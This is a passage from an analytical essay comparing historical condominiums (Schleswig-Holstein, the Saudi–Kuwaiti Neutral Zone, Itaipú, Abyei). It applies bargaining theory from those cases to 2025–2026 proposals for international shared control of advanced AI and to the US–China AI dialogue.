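The duchies of Schleswig and Holstein lie between Denmark and the river Elbe, and the king of Denmark ruled both until 1864. Holstein also belonged to the German Confederation, a league of states chaired by Austria, whose main rival was Prussia. When Denmark tried to absorb Schleswig, Austria and Prussia went to war against it together. In the Treaty of Vienna of October 1864, the Danish king gave up his rights in both duchies, and in the small duchy of Lauenburg, to the emperor of Austria and the king of Prussia jointly.

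Running the duchies jointly soon led to quarrels. In the Gastein Convention of 14 August 1865, Austria and Prussia kept joint sovereignty but divided the administration, with Austria taking Holstein and Prussia taking Schleswig. Austria also sold Prussia its rights in Lauenburg.

This apparently equal split favoured Prussia. Holstein, which Austria governed, bordered Prussian territory but was hundreds of kilometres from Austria. Prussia also gained rights inside Holstein, including control of Kiel harbour, two military roads and permission to build a canal between the North Sea and the Baltic.

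Samuels thinks the conservatism that Austria and Prussia shared helped them resist new political movements in the duchies. He names Prince Metternich as the model of this outlook, but Metternich lost power in 1848 and died in 1859, five years before the condominium began.

Events in Holstein also contradict him. Many people in the duchies wanted to become a new German state under Duke Frederick of Augustenburg. Prussia opposed this because it wanted the duchies for itself. Austria could not hold Holstein for long and preferred an independent duke to a larger Prussia, so its officials there let Frederick's supporters campaign. In January 1866 the Prussian prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, protested that Austria was encouraging revolution. The movement had become one of the partners' main disputes, although their shared conservatism was supposed to help them resist it.

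Conservatism may have delayed the war. The Prussian king was reluctant to attack a fellow monarch, and when war seemed close in the summer of 1865, the Gastein Convention postponed it, but only by ten months. In June 1866 Austria asked the Confederation to decide the future of the duchies. Prussia called this a breach of their agreements and sent troops into Holstein, and the Austrian garrison withdrew without a fight. The main fighting took place elsewhere, and Prussia won the decisive battle in Bohemia on 3 July.

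The peace terms show that the war was about more than the duchies. Austria gave up its rights there, but it also accepted the end of the German Confederation and its exclusion from the new order in Germany. Prussia annexed Hanover and several other states that had sided with Austria, and in 1867 became the head of a new federation in northern Germany.

The condition for equal sharing explains why two states might fight over duchies that were not worth a war. Suppose the duchies are worth 10, a war costs Prussia 30, and Prussia has a 0.7 chance of winning. Fighting for the duchies alone would leave Prussia 23 worse off on average, while sharing them is worth 5. Now suppose the winner will also lead Germany, which is worth 200, and the two states currently share that influence equally. Keeping the peace is then worth 105 to Prussia and fighting is worth 117. Prussia would have reason to fight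 even if it did not want the duchies.

The stakes of a condominium therefore include everything else the partners would settle by fighting. Samuels writes in a footnote that the Schleswig-Holstein condominium was only a placeholder until a shift of power let Prussia take full control. This explains its end better than his point about ideology does, and it suggests that no design for governing the duchies would have lasted much longer. He also says the divided administration made it difficult for the partners to monitor each other, but the campaign for the duke was public and Bismarck knew about it.

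### Design against duration

The table compares the three condominiums with some of the features Samuels recommends.

| Feature | New Hebrides | Sudan | Schleswig-Holstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners had equal authority | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Neutral body to settle disputes | Until 1939 | No | No |
| Partners carried out the laws together | In some services | No | Until 1865 |
| Inhabitants ran local matters | Little until the 1970s | Little until the 1940s | Little |
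| Shared ideology | Largely | No | Yes |
| Length | 74 years | 57 years | 2 years |

Sudan had none of the first three features and no shared ideology, yet it lasted far longer than Schleswig-Holstein, which had at least two. Three cases prove little, and the New Hebrides, which had the most features, did last longest. But its neutral judge was gone for more than half of that time, and Britain and France wanted the islands so little that worse rules might have worked just as well.

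The rules that reduced friction mostly let the partners avoid joint decisions. In the New Hebrides, these included separate courts for each power's nationals and the formula for splitting deficits. Ostrom's principles are about getting users to co-operate closely, so they do not account for how useful it can be for partners to have little to do with each other. The Gastein Convention also separated the partners. It ended some of their daily quarrels over administration, but those quarrels were not why Prussia wanted a war.

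Other rules only reflected the balance of power. Britain could choose Sudan's governor-general because it already controlled Egypt, and Prussia got Kiel because Austria could not easily defend Holstein. The two police forces in the New Hebrides were equal because neither partner would accept less than the other. Such rules can still show each partner what the other will tolerate, but they stop working when the balance changes.

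The rules mattered much more to the people who lived under them. An islander in the New Hebrides could lose land because of a date in the 1906 convention, and had no nationality because Britain and France did not want to compete for subjects. These grievances helped create the movement that ended the condominium. They probably did not decide when it ended, since Fiji and the Solomon Islands, which were under ordinary British rule, became independent in the same decade.

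## Oil and electricity: the Saudi–Kuwaiti Neutral Zone, the Itaipú dam and Abyei

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait share oilfields that produced about 500,000 barrels a day in the early 2010s, and Brazil and Paraguay share one of the largest power stations in the world. Both assets are valuable, and both partnerships have lasted more than fifty years. Sudan and South Sudan have in effect shared Abyei since 2011, but they have neither governed it together nor kept the peace there.

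### A desert with oil under it

In December 1922 British officials negotiated a border between Kuwait, which Britain then protected, and Najd, the sultanate that became Saudi Arabia. Nomads moved their herds across part of the area. The negotiators left that part undivided, setting aside 5,770 square kilometres of desert in which both rulers would have equal rights until they agreed on something else. They created a similar zone of 7,044 square kilometres between Najd and Iraq.

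Once geologists expected oil in the Saudi–Kuwaiti Neutral Zone, each ruler sold the rights to his undivided half. Kuwait chose a group of American independent companies in 1948, and Saudi Arabia chose the American oilman J. Paul Getty in 1949. Neither ruler owned any particular piece of ground, so the two companies had to work the same land. They found oil at Wafra in the early 1950s. A Japanese company with concessions from both governments found the offshore Khafji field in 1960.

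Oil also brought workers' camps and ports to a place that had no agreed police or courts. In 1965 the two governments agreed to partition the land. The northern half became part of Kuwait and the southern half part of Saudi Arabia, and the final border took effect in 1970. But the two states kept equal shares of the oil and gas under the whole zone.

Each country still picks its own company to manage its half. At Wafra, on the Kuwaiti side of the border, the Kuwait Gulf Oil Company works with Chevron, which took over Getty's concession and represents the Saudi share. At Khafji, the same Kuwaiti company works with a subsidiary of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. At each field, the two companies split the costs and the oil.

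The zone between Saudi Arabia and Iraq began in the same year as the Saudi–Kuwaiti zone and with the same kind of rule, but nobody ever produced oil there. Saudi Arabia and Iraq agreed to partition it in 1981 and kept nothing in common. Joint rule therefore ended in both zones, despite the difference in their value. Oil only gave the Saudis and Kuwaitis a reason to keep sharing something after they had divided the land. Iraq also had its own reasons to settle, since it was at war with Iran in 1981 and needed Saudi money.

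Dividing the land and sharing the oil suited Saudi Arabia and Kuwait because oil is easy to split equally. They did not have to agree on schools, nationality or criminal law, since each could apply its own laws on its side of the border. The Byzantine emperors and the caliphs had split the taxes of Cyprus in a similar way, but never settled who ruled the island.

The bargaining theory can also explain why Saudi Arabia, by far the stronger partner, has not taken Kuwait's half of the zone. Kuwait's share of the 500,000 barrels a day equals about 2.5 per cent of what Saudi Arabia normally pumps. Taking it would mean attacking an ally that a US-led coalition rescued from Iraq in 1991. The oil is worth billions of dollars a year, but the Saudis would lose far more by seizing it. Kuwait's share is about a tenth of its national output, but its army is too weak to take the Saudi half.

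### Five years without production

The partition also gave each government a way to obstruct the other. Chevron needed Kuwaiti permits to bring workers and equipment to Wafra, and the Kuwaitis at Khafji depended on Saudi regulators.

In 2008 Saudi Arabia extended Chevron's concession by thirty years, and Kuwait complained that nobody had consulted it. Kuwait was also building a large refinery near Al-Zour, on its coast, and wanted the land there where Chevron had its offices and housing. In October 2014 Saudi Arabia stopped production at Khafji, citing environmental rules. Chevron shut Wafra in May 2015 after failing to get permits from Kuwait.

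Neither Wafra nor Khafji produced again until February 2020, after a stoppage of nearly five years at Wafra and more than five at Khafji. The partners quarrelled over who could work where, and under whose rules. Their equal shares of the output do not seem to have been in dispute, although Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, attributed the stoppage to a disagreement over dividing the output and said it had lasted more than three years.

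Five years without production, at 500,000 barrels a day, comes to roughly 900 million barrels. At a constant $50 a barrel, each country would have lost about $22 billion in sales. This overstates the loss, because the oil stayed in the ground and both countries had other fields. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, was also limiting their total output for much of that time. When production restarted, Kuwait's oil minister promised to stay within the country's OPEC ceiling of 2.67 million barrels a day, so some of Kuwait's new oil would only have replaced oil from its other fields.

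That is probably why the dispute lasted so long. A government that would have lost its main income by stopping production would have settled sooner. The rule that the partners share the oil equally did not help them settle the dispute, because it does not cover whether to pump the oil at all.

The two governments ended the dispute with a memorandum on 24 December 2019. Kuwait News, an online newspaper, reported in January 2026 that their permanent joint committee had held its 119th meeting. Kuwait had taken over Chevron's site at Al-Zour a few days earlier, which removed one cause of the old dispute. The committee reviewed a new lane at the border crossing for oil workers with magnetic cards, and its two chairmen signed principles for taxing the operations. Kuwait News reported that the two companies at Khafji updated their 2010 joint operating agreement in February.

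War between the United States and Iran began that month and has cut both partners' exports. Saudi output fell from about 10.1 million barrels a day to 6.24 million in August, according to NDTV's *Saudi Arabia Crude Output Hits 30-Year Low As Non-Gulf Producers Step Up* (2026). Kuwait was producing 2 million in October, down from 2.6 million. Kuwait's national oil company told EnterpriseAM that it was in talks to join a proposed Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea (*East-West pipeline could become shared Gulf export infrastructure as Kuwait eyes joining*, 2026). Oil from the shared fields normally leaves through the Gulf as well, so the partners have the same problem and a strong reason to stay on good terms.

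### Itaipú: half each, on paper

Brazil and Paraguay came to share the Paraná river because they could not agree on their border around the Guaíra falls. Risden Junior (2022), then the Brazilian head of the Itaipú company, traced the dispute to colonial times in a presentation to Brazil's Congress. Brazil stationed soldiers in the area in 1965. In June 1966 the two governments agreed to study the river's potential for electricity and to divide any power equally.

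Brazil and Paraguay signed the treaty to build the Itaipú dam in April 1973. *Economics, Politics and Hydroelectric Power* recounts that engineers closed the gates in October 1982 and the rising lake covered Guaíra Falls, the largest in the Americas. The lake also flooded much of the land the two countries had disputed.

The Itaipú treaty describes the river's water as belonging to Brazil and Paraguay "in condominium", but the two countries share no land. Article VII, in the English text published by the United Nations, provides that the works change no boundary and give neither state ownership or jurisdiction over the other's territory. Like Saudi Arabia and Kuwait after 1970, they kept separate territories and shared the output of one resource.

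The treaty created a binational company, also called Itaipú. The two countries' electricity utilities each hold half of its capital, according to the Spanish text published by MOPC, Paraguay's public works ministry. Brazil lent Paraguay the money for its half. *Anexo C do Tratado de Itaipu* (Paes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2019) explains that the two countries own every asset equally, so each is entitled to half the output whichever turbines are running. Six Brazilian and six Paraguayan directors run the company and must decide by consensus.

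Annex C of the Itaipú treaty sets out how the partners pay for power. Each utility reserves part of the plant's capacity and pays a monthly tariff per kilowatt reserved. The annex requires the company's yearly income to equal its costs, which included repaying the dam's construction debt until February 2023.

### The share Paraguay could not use

Over the Itaipú plant's lifetime, Brazil has used 92 per cent of the electricity and Paraguay 8 per cent, according to *Oportunidad para el desarrollo sustentable del Paraguay* (2026), a column in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Under the treaty, each country may acquire whatever the other doesn't use, and Paraguay may not sell its surplus to anyone else. Brazil pays the tariff on this surplus and also compensates Paraguay.

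Paraguay can sell its surplus Itaipú power only to Brazil, so it can't expect a good price. Since 2024 Brazil has paid $50 per megawatt-hour, $37.40 in tariff and $12.60 in compensation, according to a critic in ABC Color's *¿Defenderá Alliana a la patria en Itaipú?* (2026). Another columnist, in ABC Color's *¿Aislar la revisión del Anexo C?* (2026), puts the average payment since 1984 at less than $5. He also complains that Brazilians have always held the technical and financial directorates. Both writers are campaigning for a better deal, but their main complaint is fair. Paraguay's government has argued for years that other buyers would pay more.

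Paraguay's half was therefore worth much less to it than Brazil's half was to Brazil. The rule on the unused share gave Brazil most of the benefit, which probably helps to explain why it accepted equal ownership despite having about thirty times Paraguay's population.

That rule is becoming less important. Paraguay took 23 per cent of the output in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2025, and may reach its full half by 2030, according to *Como acordo EUA-Paraguai afeta o lado brasileiro da Itaipu* (Fantin, 2026). Its unused share in 2025 was about 10,000 gigawatt-hours, so each extra $10 per megawatt-hour would have brought it about $100 million that year. In October 2026 the United States announced an AI data centre in Paraguay that would run on Itaipú's power and could use up the surplus sooner.

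### The tariff and the spies

The partners were due to revise Annex C in August 2023, fifty years after the treaty took effect. With the debt repaid, a tariff that only covered costs would have fallen sharply. Brazil wants the lower tariff because its consumers buy most of the electricity. Paraguay's government wants a higher one because the company spends the extra money on public projects in both countries.

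In May 2024 Brazil and Paraguay compromised on a tariff of $19.28 per kilowatt a month for three years, after which it is supposed to cover only operating costs. They also agreed in principle that Paraguay could then sell its surplus on the Brazilian market. The revenue figures below assume that the two utilities reserve 12,135 megawatts, the amount the first columnist uses.

| Period | Tariff per kilowatt a month | Revenue a year |
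|---|---|---|
| Until 2021 | $22.60 | $3.3 billion |
| 2023 | $16.71 | $2.4 billion |
| 2024–2026 | $19.28 | $2.8 billion |
| Brazil's aim from 2027 | $10–12 | $1.5–1.7 billion |

A high Itaipú tariff benefits Paraguay less than it seems to, because Paraguayans pay part of it themselves. Suppose the tariff brings in $1.2 billion a year more than the plant costs to run, and each country receives half, $600 million. If Paraguay's utility pays a third of the total bill, $400 million of the extra came from Paraguayans, and the country is only $200 million better off. Once the utility pays half the bill, the country gains nothing. Paraguay and Brazil will then have much less to argue about, although Paraguay's government will still prefer a high tariff and its electricity users a low one.

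The talks stopped in April 2025 after Brazil admitted that its intelligence agency had spied on Paraguay in 2022. According to Brazilian press reports at the time, the agents wanted to learn Paraguay's position on the tariff. The plant kept running and both sides kept paying while the talks were suspended. Swissinfo's *Gobiernos de Paraguay y Brasil discutirán "próximamente" nuevas bases de Anexo C* reports that both governments now consider the matter closed and resumed talks in December 2025.

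Paraguay's politics then caused another delay. In November 2026 the Senate removed President Santiago Peña over his links to a failed bank, and Pedro Alliana took over. The Paraguayan and Brazilian foreign ministers met on 25 November and aimed to fix a tariff before the old one expired on 31 December, leaving Annex C for 2027. The deadline for the annex had already slipped from 2024 to 2025 and to 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú* (2026).

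At the end of November, Brazil and Paraguay were still far apart on Itaipú's tariff. In ABC Color's *Tarifa de Itaipú* (2026), the plant's new Paraguayan director said that a tariff set at cost would not pay for its modernisation, which will cost about $900 million. A Paraguayan member of the board proposed keeping the present tariff for another year or cutting it by two dollars a year.

Both parliaments must also approve any new annex. In *Itaipú* (Bogarín, 2026), Pedro Ferreira, a former head of Paraguay's electricity utility, said that Brazil's Congress would reject an annex signed with President Lula because his opponents had gained seats in the October elections.

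### How much the dam does on its own

Brazil and Paraguay cannot divide the Itaipú dam, and a fight that damaged it would leave both with less electricity. These facts alone are probably not enough to keep the treaty in force, because Brazil might be able to seize the plant quickly without damaging it. Brazil could probably then run the plant alone, since its engineers already hold the main technical posts.

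Brazil has little reason to seize the whole dam. It would gain mainly the electricity that Paraguay now uses, about 25,800 gigawatt-hours in 2025. At the present export price that is worth around $1.3 billion, well under 0.1 per cent of Brazil's annual GDP. To get it, Brazil would have to occupy Paraguayan soil and cut off most of its neighbour's electricity, which would wreck its standing in South America. As with Kuwait's oil, the resource is valuable, but the stronger partner has little at stake.

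The Itaipú plant does more to keep Brazil and Paraguay working together day to day than the Neutral Zone's oil does for Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but water that flows past the turbines is gone. Paraguay also gets about 90 per cent of its electricity from Itaipú and couldn't shut it down to win an argument about price. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped production for five years over an arguably smaller dispute.

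The rules still matter a good deal to Paraguay. Without equal votes and consensus, Brazil could have set the tariff as it liked. The existing annex also gives the partners terms to use when they miss a deadline. ANE, Brazil's academy of engineering, notes that Yacyretá, the dam Argentina and Paraguay jointly own further down the river, passed its forty-year review date without agreement. That plant also kept running.

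### Abyei: joint bodies that never met the need

Abyei covers about 10,500 square kilometres between Sudan and South Sudan, and about 124,000 people live there. Most belong to the Ngok Dinka, who have ties to South Sudan. Each dry season, Misseriya herders from Sudan bring their cattle through the area for water and grass.

The 2005 peace agreement between Sudan's government and southern rebels gave Abyei a special status under both sides. It gave half of the oil revenue to the national government, 42 per cent to the south, and 2 per cent each to four others, namely the two neighbouring regions, the Ngok Dinka and the Misseriya. Residents were to vote in January 2011 on whether to belong to the north or the south. allAfrica's *Sudan-South Sudan* (2024) reports that the vote was postponed indefinitely because of disagreements over the process. The main dispute was whether Misseriya herders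 who spend only part of the year in Abyei could vote, which would probably have decided the result.

Sudan's army seized Abyei town in May 2011, and more than 100,000 people fled. The next month, just before South Sudan became independent, the two sides signed a temporary agreement for running the area.

| What they agreed in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A joint oversight committee with two members from each side | It met irregularly, with long gaps |
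| One administration, with a southern head and a northern deputy | They never formed it, and each government later appointed its own |
| A joint police service | It still did not exist in late 2026 |
| Both armies to withdraw | Sudan's left in 2012 but kept police at an oilfield; South Sudanese troops came back later |
| A United Nations peacekeeping force | It arrived in 2011 and is still there |

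The only body that functioned in Abyei was the UN peacekeeping force, which Sudan and South Sudan did not have to run. Eye Radio's *UN renews Abyei peacekeeping mission for another year* credits the peacekeepers with reducing large-scale conflict, though local clashes continue. In 2013 armed Misseriya killed the paramount chief of the Ngok Dinka while he was travelling in a UN convoy, and a peacekeeper also died. Later that year the Ngok Dinka held their own referendum and voted almost unanimously to join South Sudan, but neither government recognised it. In January 2024, violence killed 52 people, including two peacekeepers. The attackers were mostly other South Sudanese, so not all of Abyei's violence comes from the rivalry between the two states.

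In November 2026 the UN Security Council extended its mission in Abyei for another year. It again called for the joint police service and demanded that unauthorised forces leave, including the Rapid Support Forces, the militia fighting Sudan's army in a civil war that began in 2023. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that African members of the council objected to tying the mission's future to political steps outside the mission's control. ABC Color's *La ONU prorroga por un año su misión en Abyei* (2026) reports that South Sudan had put Abyei on the constituency map for its December elections.

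### Why the oil and the dam stayed shared

Oil explains less of Abyei's troubles than news reports suggest when they still call the area oil-rich. In 2009 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague redrew Abyei's boundaries and left the largest fields outside them. The remaining fields are small compared with Wafra or Khafji. If high value were the main danger, Abyei should have become easier to share after 2009.

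Sudan and South Sudan can also share oil money. Nearly all of South Sudan's oil reaches the sea through Sudanese pipelines, for which Sudan charges a fee. South Sudan shut down its wells in 2012 in a dispute over the fee, at great cost to both countries, but they reached a deal and exports resumed. The arrangement has lasted through civil wars in both. So bad relations between the two countries cannot fully explain what happened in Abyei.

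More importantly, the other partners settled who governed the land, or left their borders alone, before they divided the proceeds. In Abyei, the two governments left sovereignty to a future vote, so any change in who lived there or who policed it could change the result. Neither has wanted to admit the other's police or register voters likely to oppose it. A clause like the Antarctic Treaty's, which stops new activity from strengthening a claim, would not have helped, because Abyei has residents who want a say in its future.

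The people of Abyei also need particular places. A 2 per cent share of the oil revenue does little for a Misseriya herder whose cattle need water in March or a Ngok Dinka farmer whose village has burned down. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Brazil and Paraguay had to divide oil or electricity, which can be measured, and few people's homes depended on the result. But grazing can be shared too. In many years the herders and the Dinka have agreed on routes and dates with the UN's help, and these local agreements have probably done more good than the committee the two governments set up.

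The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Brazil and Paraguay also controlled their own armed forces. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait settled their dispute, oil workers returned to the fields within weeks. Sudan and South Sudan could both agree to leave Abyei, but armed men whom neither government commands would still be there.

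## What the cases suggest for shared control of advanced AI

Saudi Arabia and Brazil would gain little, relative to their size, by seizing Kuwait's oil or Paraguay's electricity. Advanced AI might add far more to the power of a state that controlled it alone. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have governments share either the systems or the decision not to build them. The proposals refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which means AI that is far better than people at all mental work.

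### Three proposals

The most detailed plan is in MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought. The United States would found a joint project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the countries that are essential to making AI chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The members would stop training the most advanced models for AI research on their own. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and would own the resulting models. MacAskill divides the shares like this:

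- United States: 52 per cent.
- Other founding members together: 15 per cent.
- All countries that agree not to train such models themselves: 10 per cent.
- On sale to other countries and to companies: 23 per cent.

Governments would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

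Without the requirement for the founders' consent, the United States could reach two-thirds alone if companies bought all of the last 23 per cent of shares and only voting shares counted. It would then have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. MacAskill lists both requirements in his summary, but the voting rule in his draft treaty mentions only shares.

MacAskill's main precautions are meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI. Half the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for every data centre. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. He admits that the United States might not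 accept the kill switches.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory, which would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power that runs the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. Goldstein and Salib don't explain how the governments would settle disagreements or what would happen if one of them left.

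The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants the two countries to stop superintelligence instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt governed by an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China. The halt would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

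| Proposal | What the partners share | Who decides | Who owns the results | Response to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | One project, with its models and chips | Weighted votes, with an American majority | The joint organisation | Kill switches, split weights, exclusion from AI trade |
| Goldstein and Salib | One laboratory and its base model | Not specified | Each country gets its own version | Not specified |
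| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research | A council led by the United States and China | Nobody builds superintelligence; current AI stays in use | Sanctions, export controls and, if needed, disruption of the work |

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than this. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

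Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and leader of the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

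The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the next round of the dialogue, which the two sides had confirmed for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Whether that round took place is unconfirmed. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) argued in a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the governments to compare ways of testing models before release.

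The dialogue gives neither country a share in anything the other owns. A government that walked out would lose some information and goodwill, so either side could easily continue the talks or abandon them. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should develop and govern AI jointly, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Goldstein and Salib consider equal computing power essential, and current American policy aims for the opposite.

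### High stakes and cheap defection

MacAskill takes Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as his model, and Goldstein and Salib reason from nuclear arms control. Applying the record of condominiums to AI is therefore an inference from the earlier cases, not one of their findings.

Low stakes explain much of that record, but the stakes of advanced AI are high. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Even if they are only partly right, AI's value is high and rising. Andorra's value also rose, but annexation would have destroyed much of its new wealth, which depended on low taxes. An AI system, however, would probably work just as well for a new owner.

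A war between nuclear powers would be so costly that even a prize this large might not justify one, but a partner could defect without a war. Goldstein and Salib worry that a government would share an inferior model while secretly building a better one, which would mainly take chips, electricity and researchers' time. The c in the condition for equal sharing has to be the cost of the cheapest way to defect, and secret training is much cheaper than an invasion.

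Supporters of a joint AI laboratory hope to make it the best in the world, so that neither country could overtake it alone. This would work only if both governments kept putting most of their AI funding and talent into it. Each country's researchers would also learn all of the laboratory's results, so a secret national project could start from the latest ones.

The partners also cannot easily judge who is ahead. Governments can count missiles, but AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are unreliable, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two states could go to war with each expecting to win, and such a disagreement is harder to settle when the prize is more valuable.

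Distance gives no protection either. Oregon was remote until families could reach it by wagon, but Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in data centres on other continents, which is why the new American rules cover overseas data centres.

Many of the lasting arrangements, including those for Andorra and Moresnet, limited military use separately from civilian use. States sharing control of advanced AI would find this harder, because the same general-purpose model can help to design both medicines and weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers only the decision to launch a major operation, and an inspector outside a command centre could not tell whether a person had really made that decision.

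Scher and colleagues think partners could verify compliance with their proposed AI agreement because the most advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. The need for these chips would make it hard for anyone to gain from a breach, roughly as the climate does under the Antarctic Treaty. But algorithms improve each year, so a model trained with the same amount of computing can do more. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, though it is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

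### Leaving with a copy

A partner in a joint AI project could copy the model and leave with all of it, which Brazil could not do with the Itaipú dam. Goldstein and Salib treat copying as an advantage because a country loses nothing by sharing its model. Copying makes the proceeds easier to divide than oil or electricity, but it also removes a reason to stay in the project.

Copying also makes a departure less harmful in one respect, because a state that leaves with a copy of the model doesn't deprive its partner of it, as a state that seizes a shared island does. The balance between the two states then depends on who has more chips to run the model and who improves it faster. If one side could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other, as in an example Goldstein and Salib give, equal access to the model would do little to balance their power.

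Chips and power stations are more like territory than models are. They are in a particular place, and two countries can't use the same chip for different work at the same moment. A workable sharing rule would therefore probably have to divide the computing power. MacAskill's split weights are meant to stop any founding country from leaving with a usable copy of the model. Even if they worked, a country could still take home its researchers and what they had learned.

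### When sole control protects itself

Seizing Moresnet's zinc would not have made Prussia much stronger. With advanced AI, a successful defection could itself shift the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace a world of separate powers with a hierarchy. It would then be very hard for anyone to take the system back.

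The prospect of future dealings between the governing states did much to protect small shared territories. A state might win so decisively with AI that no rival could retaliate, and then that prospect would not restrain it.

The shift could also be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving as if the computing used to train them grew more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in computing. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Partners in AI would have to check each other far more often than the Swiss cantons, which could check their bailiffs' accounts once a year.

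Some scholars doubt that a lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Fearon, whose theory of war explains why fast power shifts are dangerous, argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spying to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, joint control of AI would be closer to joint control of a valuable territory. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis.

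AGI might help countries make binding commitments. This would ease the commitment problem directly, but that help would come only once the power shift was already under way.

### Fear of the other side's monopoly

Buffer value is the explanation for lasting condominiums that fits AI best. The United States and China may each care more about keeping the other from having superintelligence alone than about owning it. Goldstein and Salib write that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. That would give each country a much stronger motive than France had for keeping Spain out of Andorra.

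Suppose a partner loses nothing by the act of defecting, gains sole control of the technology if it succeeds, and leaves the rival with sole control if it fails. The worse it would be to live under the rival's monopoly, the more confident the partner must be of success before defecting is worthwhile. The table compares an equal share in the technology with an agreement not to build it, under which each partner gives up the benefits.

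| Harm from the rival's monopoly, compared with the value of one's own | Equal sharing pays up to this chance of success | A ban pays up to this chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| Half as great | 67% | 33% |
| Equally great | 75% | 50% |
| Ten times as great | 95% | 91% |

The chance of success at which a partner would defect is the same however valuable the technology is. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a partner with a 70 per cent chance of success would keep to equal sharing but break a ban. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, the same partner would keep to either. A government 99 per cent sure of winning would defect in all these cases.

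Bessent has said China is probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An American government that believed this would see less need to share control. The risk is greatest if one partner gets far ahead in secret, because it would know its chances were good while the other still believed the chances were even.

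### Agreeing before anyone has won

The best time to agree is while neither side knows who will win. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of ending up in sole control. A guaranteed 20 per cent of what the technology yields would give it the same amount on average, but would be worth more to a government that benefits less from each further gain. If a share is valued at its square root, a common way to model this, the guaranteed 20 per cent is worth 0.45 and the 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.20.

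On this assumption, the weaker country would accept any guaranteed share above 4 per cent. The stronger one, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, would accept anything above 64 per cent. Both would therefore prefer sharing to racing if the weaker country received between 4 and 36 per cent, even if racing cost nothing. In the earlier example of a territory worth 1,000, the acceptable divisions covered only two percentage points, because each partner valued each additional unit as much as the last.

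Once a country has won the race to advanced AI, sharing control would not leave it better off. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if governments work on them before the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

MacAskill's draft treaty partly goes against this advice. It would set up an interim arrangement, which the members would replace with a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They might therefore settle the lasting terms just after the power shift, when the strongest member would have the least reason to compromise.

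The case for a sure share is also weaker for a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival. A fifth of a vast fortune would make a country rich, but a fifth of the world's military power might leave it at the mercy of whoever held the rest. The commitment problem also remains, since the winner would no longer need to keep its promise to share.

### Objections to sharing

MacAskill is tentative about an international project. He writes that it might be slow and bureaucratic, that more members would make secrets harder to protect, and that it would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might make AI safe enough.

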